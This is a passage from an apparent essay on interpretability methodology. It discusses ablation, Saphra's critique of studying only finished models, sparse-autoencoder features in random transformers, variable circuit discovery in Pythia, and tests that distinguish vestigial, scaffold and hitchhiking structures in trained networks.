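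A network can depend on a part that does not improve its loss. Suppose a signal passes through two weights, a and b, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)², which is zero when ab = 1. One network ends training with a = 1 and b = 1, and another ends with a = 2 and b = 0.5 because it started closer to those values. In the first network, b passes the signal on unchanged, so bypassing it has no effect. In the second, bypassing b doubles the output and raises the loss from 0 to 0.5. The second network needs b, but a network with only the weight a, set to 1, would also have zero loss.

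A large ablation effect shows that a network depends on a structure, but not that the structure made the network better. Singh and colleagues' transformers may be an example, since they came to depend on a first layer that their final strategy does not need.

### Interpretability creationism

Naomi Saphra argues that researchers need to study training to understand why a network has the structures it does. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she uses the title as a label for methods that examine only the finished model. She compares them to an old European belief about cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests. People admired the nesting bird as a generous host to the cuckoo chick. Only an account of how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved showed that the host was being exploited.

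Saphra describes nearly making such a mistake herself. She and her coauthors had trained text classifiers from many random seeds and found that they formed clusters that generalized differently. They suspected that some runs had become trapped in a worse solution, but those runs might just have needed more training to reach the better cluster. The finished models alone could not settle this. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it over time, although some other models did move to the better cluster.

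In her 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, she extended the criticism to ablation. If disabling a neuron ruins a model's French, the neuron may be responsible for French, or it may interact strongly with the parts that are responsible. She suggests two more kinds of evidence. A structure should appear at about the same time as the behaviour it causes, as grammatical attention and grammatical ability did in BERT. The structure and the behaviour should also vary together across many training runs that differ only in their random seeds.

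Both kinds of evidence help, but a hitchhiking feature could pass both tests. It grows alongside a useful feature and may be stronger in runs where that feature is stronger. To rule this out, researchers have to change the structure during training separately from the features that develop with it.

Saphra accepts much of this. In her essay in The Gradient, she acknowledges that causal claims require interventions, not just observations of training. She also agrees that finished models can support simpler claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property or that some information is still accessible. In the interview, she says that early events expected to matter sometimes turn out not to.

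In a June 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, set a more ambitious goal. They want theories that let developers predict a model's properties before training ends, correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. They concede that explaining why a finished model gave a particular output is useful, for example to meet legal requirements, and that quick fixes after training are often necessary for safety. They also warn that prediction alone is not understanding, since one can fit a curve to past runs without knowing what causes the trend.

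These concessions don't undermine the main argument, because it is about functions in Wright's sense, and interventions on a finished model can establish functions only in Cummins's sense. Saphra's advice is hard to follow mainly because companies rarely release checkpoints and large models usually come from a single training run.

### Readable features in random networks

Researchers should check that training built a feature before asking why it did. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by comparing trained models with null models, which have the same design but no learned computation. They trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

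| Version | Token vectors | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Partly randomized | Trained | Random |
| Fully randomized | Random | Random |
| Untrained | Original starting values | Original starting values |
| Control | New random vector at every occurrence | Trained |

In the two randomized versions, each random matrix had the same mean and variance as the trained matrix it replaced. The control removed any consistent link between a token and its vector, so its features should have been impossible to describe.

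Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A large language model wrote a description of each feature from text that activated it. The same model then received passages with some tokens marked and used the description to predict whether those tokens activated the feature. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

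The control scored close to chance, as expected, but in many settings the randomized and untrained versions scored about as well as the trained model. The gap was larger in the smallest models, and earlier researchers had found that such scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers.

Many features in the random models respond to a single word. For example, one feature in the untrained version of the largest model was most active on "trainers". Such features are easy to describe, and a network can have them without training because random weights still turn the same token into similar activations each time.

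To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

−Σ p ln p,

where p is each token's share of the feature's total activation. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to 20 tokens has an entropy of about 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the randomized models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained model had features that were both widely spread and easy to describe.

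Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not show that an autoencoder has found learned computation, and recommend comparing every result with a random network. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing meaningful in trained models. They leave open why random networks produce such readable features. Text may already consist of sparse features that random weights preserve, or random layers may make activations sparser. Their toy experiments gave some support to both explanations.

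### Different circuits for the same behaviour

A circuit's existence is also less certain than it seems, because the search method helps determine which circuit researchers find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Pythia models continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers chose tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They used an automated search that repeatedly removes the connections that least affect the output. They ran it three times for each condition in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

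The circuits found for rare and common tokens contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models process rare tokens differently. Connections found only with one band of tokens also helped with the others, and repeated searches with the same band gave different circuits. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

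To check that their tests could detect specialization, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components. The tests detected this difference, but in the Pythia models the tests could still have missed differences in accuracy smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on the model.

In the earlier toy example, either of two components, A and B, is enough. The search removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other, so different test orders produce different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues liken band-specific connections to spandrels, but their being specific to one band is a by-product of the search and does not explain why training built them.

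Many researchers evaluate a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including those the search rejected. This inflated the circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Pruning can also find circuits that the model does not use. In one experiment, researchers pruned a small language model for a nonsense task: following a sentence about a boy with "is" and one about a girl with "when". About 30 components were enough for more than 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to learn this task. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10. Even 1,000 components contain more than 10⁵⁷ different sets of 30, and some sets can give the right answer by accident once the rest of the network is removed.

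A pruned circuit can use a different method from the full model's, even on a real task. In a circuit for choosing "he" or "she", one attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, but in the full model it attended strongly to the name. Tests of a circuit should therefore check, as well as its answers, whether its components behave as they do in the full model and whether it makes the same mistakes as the model on unfamiliar inputs.

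Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating one level as the true one. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a division of a network by how well it helps researchers predict what the network does and intervene on it. This fits Cummins's view that functions depend on what researchers want to explain. Some circuits are still better than others, though, because whether a head attends to the name in the full model does not depend on anyone's goals.

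### Which tests separate the explanations

The explanations for idle structure predict different results when researchers remove the structure or change how training works. The first table shows how removing the structure is expected to affect the loss, assuming researchers can target it precisely.

| Explanation | Ablate now | Ablate at earlier checkpoints | Retrain with it suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
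| Leftover starting weights | No change | No change | No change |
| Regularization or optimizer | No change, or a rise if other parts depend on it | Same as now | No change |
| Hitchhiking | No change | No change, or a rise if it once stood in for the useful feature | No change |
| Circuit sharing | Rise only where the feature is useful | Same as now | No change if suppressed only where useless |
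| Interference | No change or a slight fall | Same as now | Rise if useful features are lost too |
| Vestigial structure | No change | Rise | No change, unless it was also a scaffold |
| Scaffold | No change | Rise or no change | Rise |
| Pre-caching | Rise only at later positions | Same, once later positions use it | Rise at later positions |
| Rare use | Rise only on certain inputs | Same, once the use has developed | Rise on those inputs |
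| Backup | Rise only if the main component is also removed | Same, or a larger rise if it was once the main component | No change while the main component works |

The second table shows what should happen to the structure itself under different training conditions. A dash means the explanation makes no clear prediction.

| Explanation | Change the seed | Change the optimizer or decay | Widen the network | Block one gradient path |
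|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover starting weights | Details change | Decay removes it | More of it | – |
| Regularization or optimizer | Returns | Changes or disappears | Returns | – |
| Hitchhiking | Returns if the data link the features | May grow or shrink | – | Disappears if useful updates can't reach it |
| Circuit sharing | Returns | Returns | Returns | Disappears if positions have separate weights |
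| Interference | Different features may overlap | Strong decay reduces it by dropping features | Shrinks | – |
| Vestigial structure | Returns if training passes through the same stages | Decay removes it | May last longer | – |
| Scaffold | Returns unless there is another way to learn | – | – | – |
| Pre-caching | Returns | Returns | Returns | Disappears if later losses can't reach it |
| Rare use | Returns | Strong decay may remove it | May be stronger | – |
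| Backup | Different components may take the role | – | – | – |

No single test is enough to show why a structure exists, because several explanations make mostly the same predictions. A structure can also have more than one cause. For example, circuit sharing may maintain a pre-cached feature even when gradients are blocked, as in Rofin and colleagues' Majority task.

When Leavitt and Morcos suppressed class selectivity in the neurons of image classifiers throughout training, accuracy rose in one network. In Quanta Magazine, Saphra uses this kind of result to illustrate that a property may be vestigial. But we would expect the same result if selectivity were a hitchhiker or a side effect of the optimizer, so it doesn't show that selectivity was ever useful.

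Ablating a structure at earlier checkpoints can show whether it was useful earlier in training. Biderman and colleagues credit Ranadive and colleagues (2023) with showing that selective neurons are a remnant of early training. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, these neurons appeared during the first few passes through the data, then became less common without disappearing. Ablating them early in training harmed the network, although earlier researchers had found that finished networks worked without them. This matches the predictions for a vestigial structure and counts against the explanation that the neurons are left over from the starting weights.

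Ranadive and colleagues also found that suppressing selectivity early in training harmed the finished ResNet-50, while suppressing it later had little effect. Selectivity was therefore probably a scaffold in that network as well. Leavitt and Morcos's result suggests either that selectivity was not a scaffold in their smaller network, or that their penalty left enough of it for early learning.

It is less clear why some selectivity remains. Researchers could increase weight decay after the early phase and see whether the selectivity fades faster without any loss of accuracy. If it did, the remaining selectivity would probably be a neutral leftover. If it lasted much longer than decay alone would allow, gradient updates must be maintaining it, either because it is still useful or because it is now tied to something that is.
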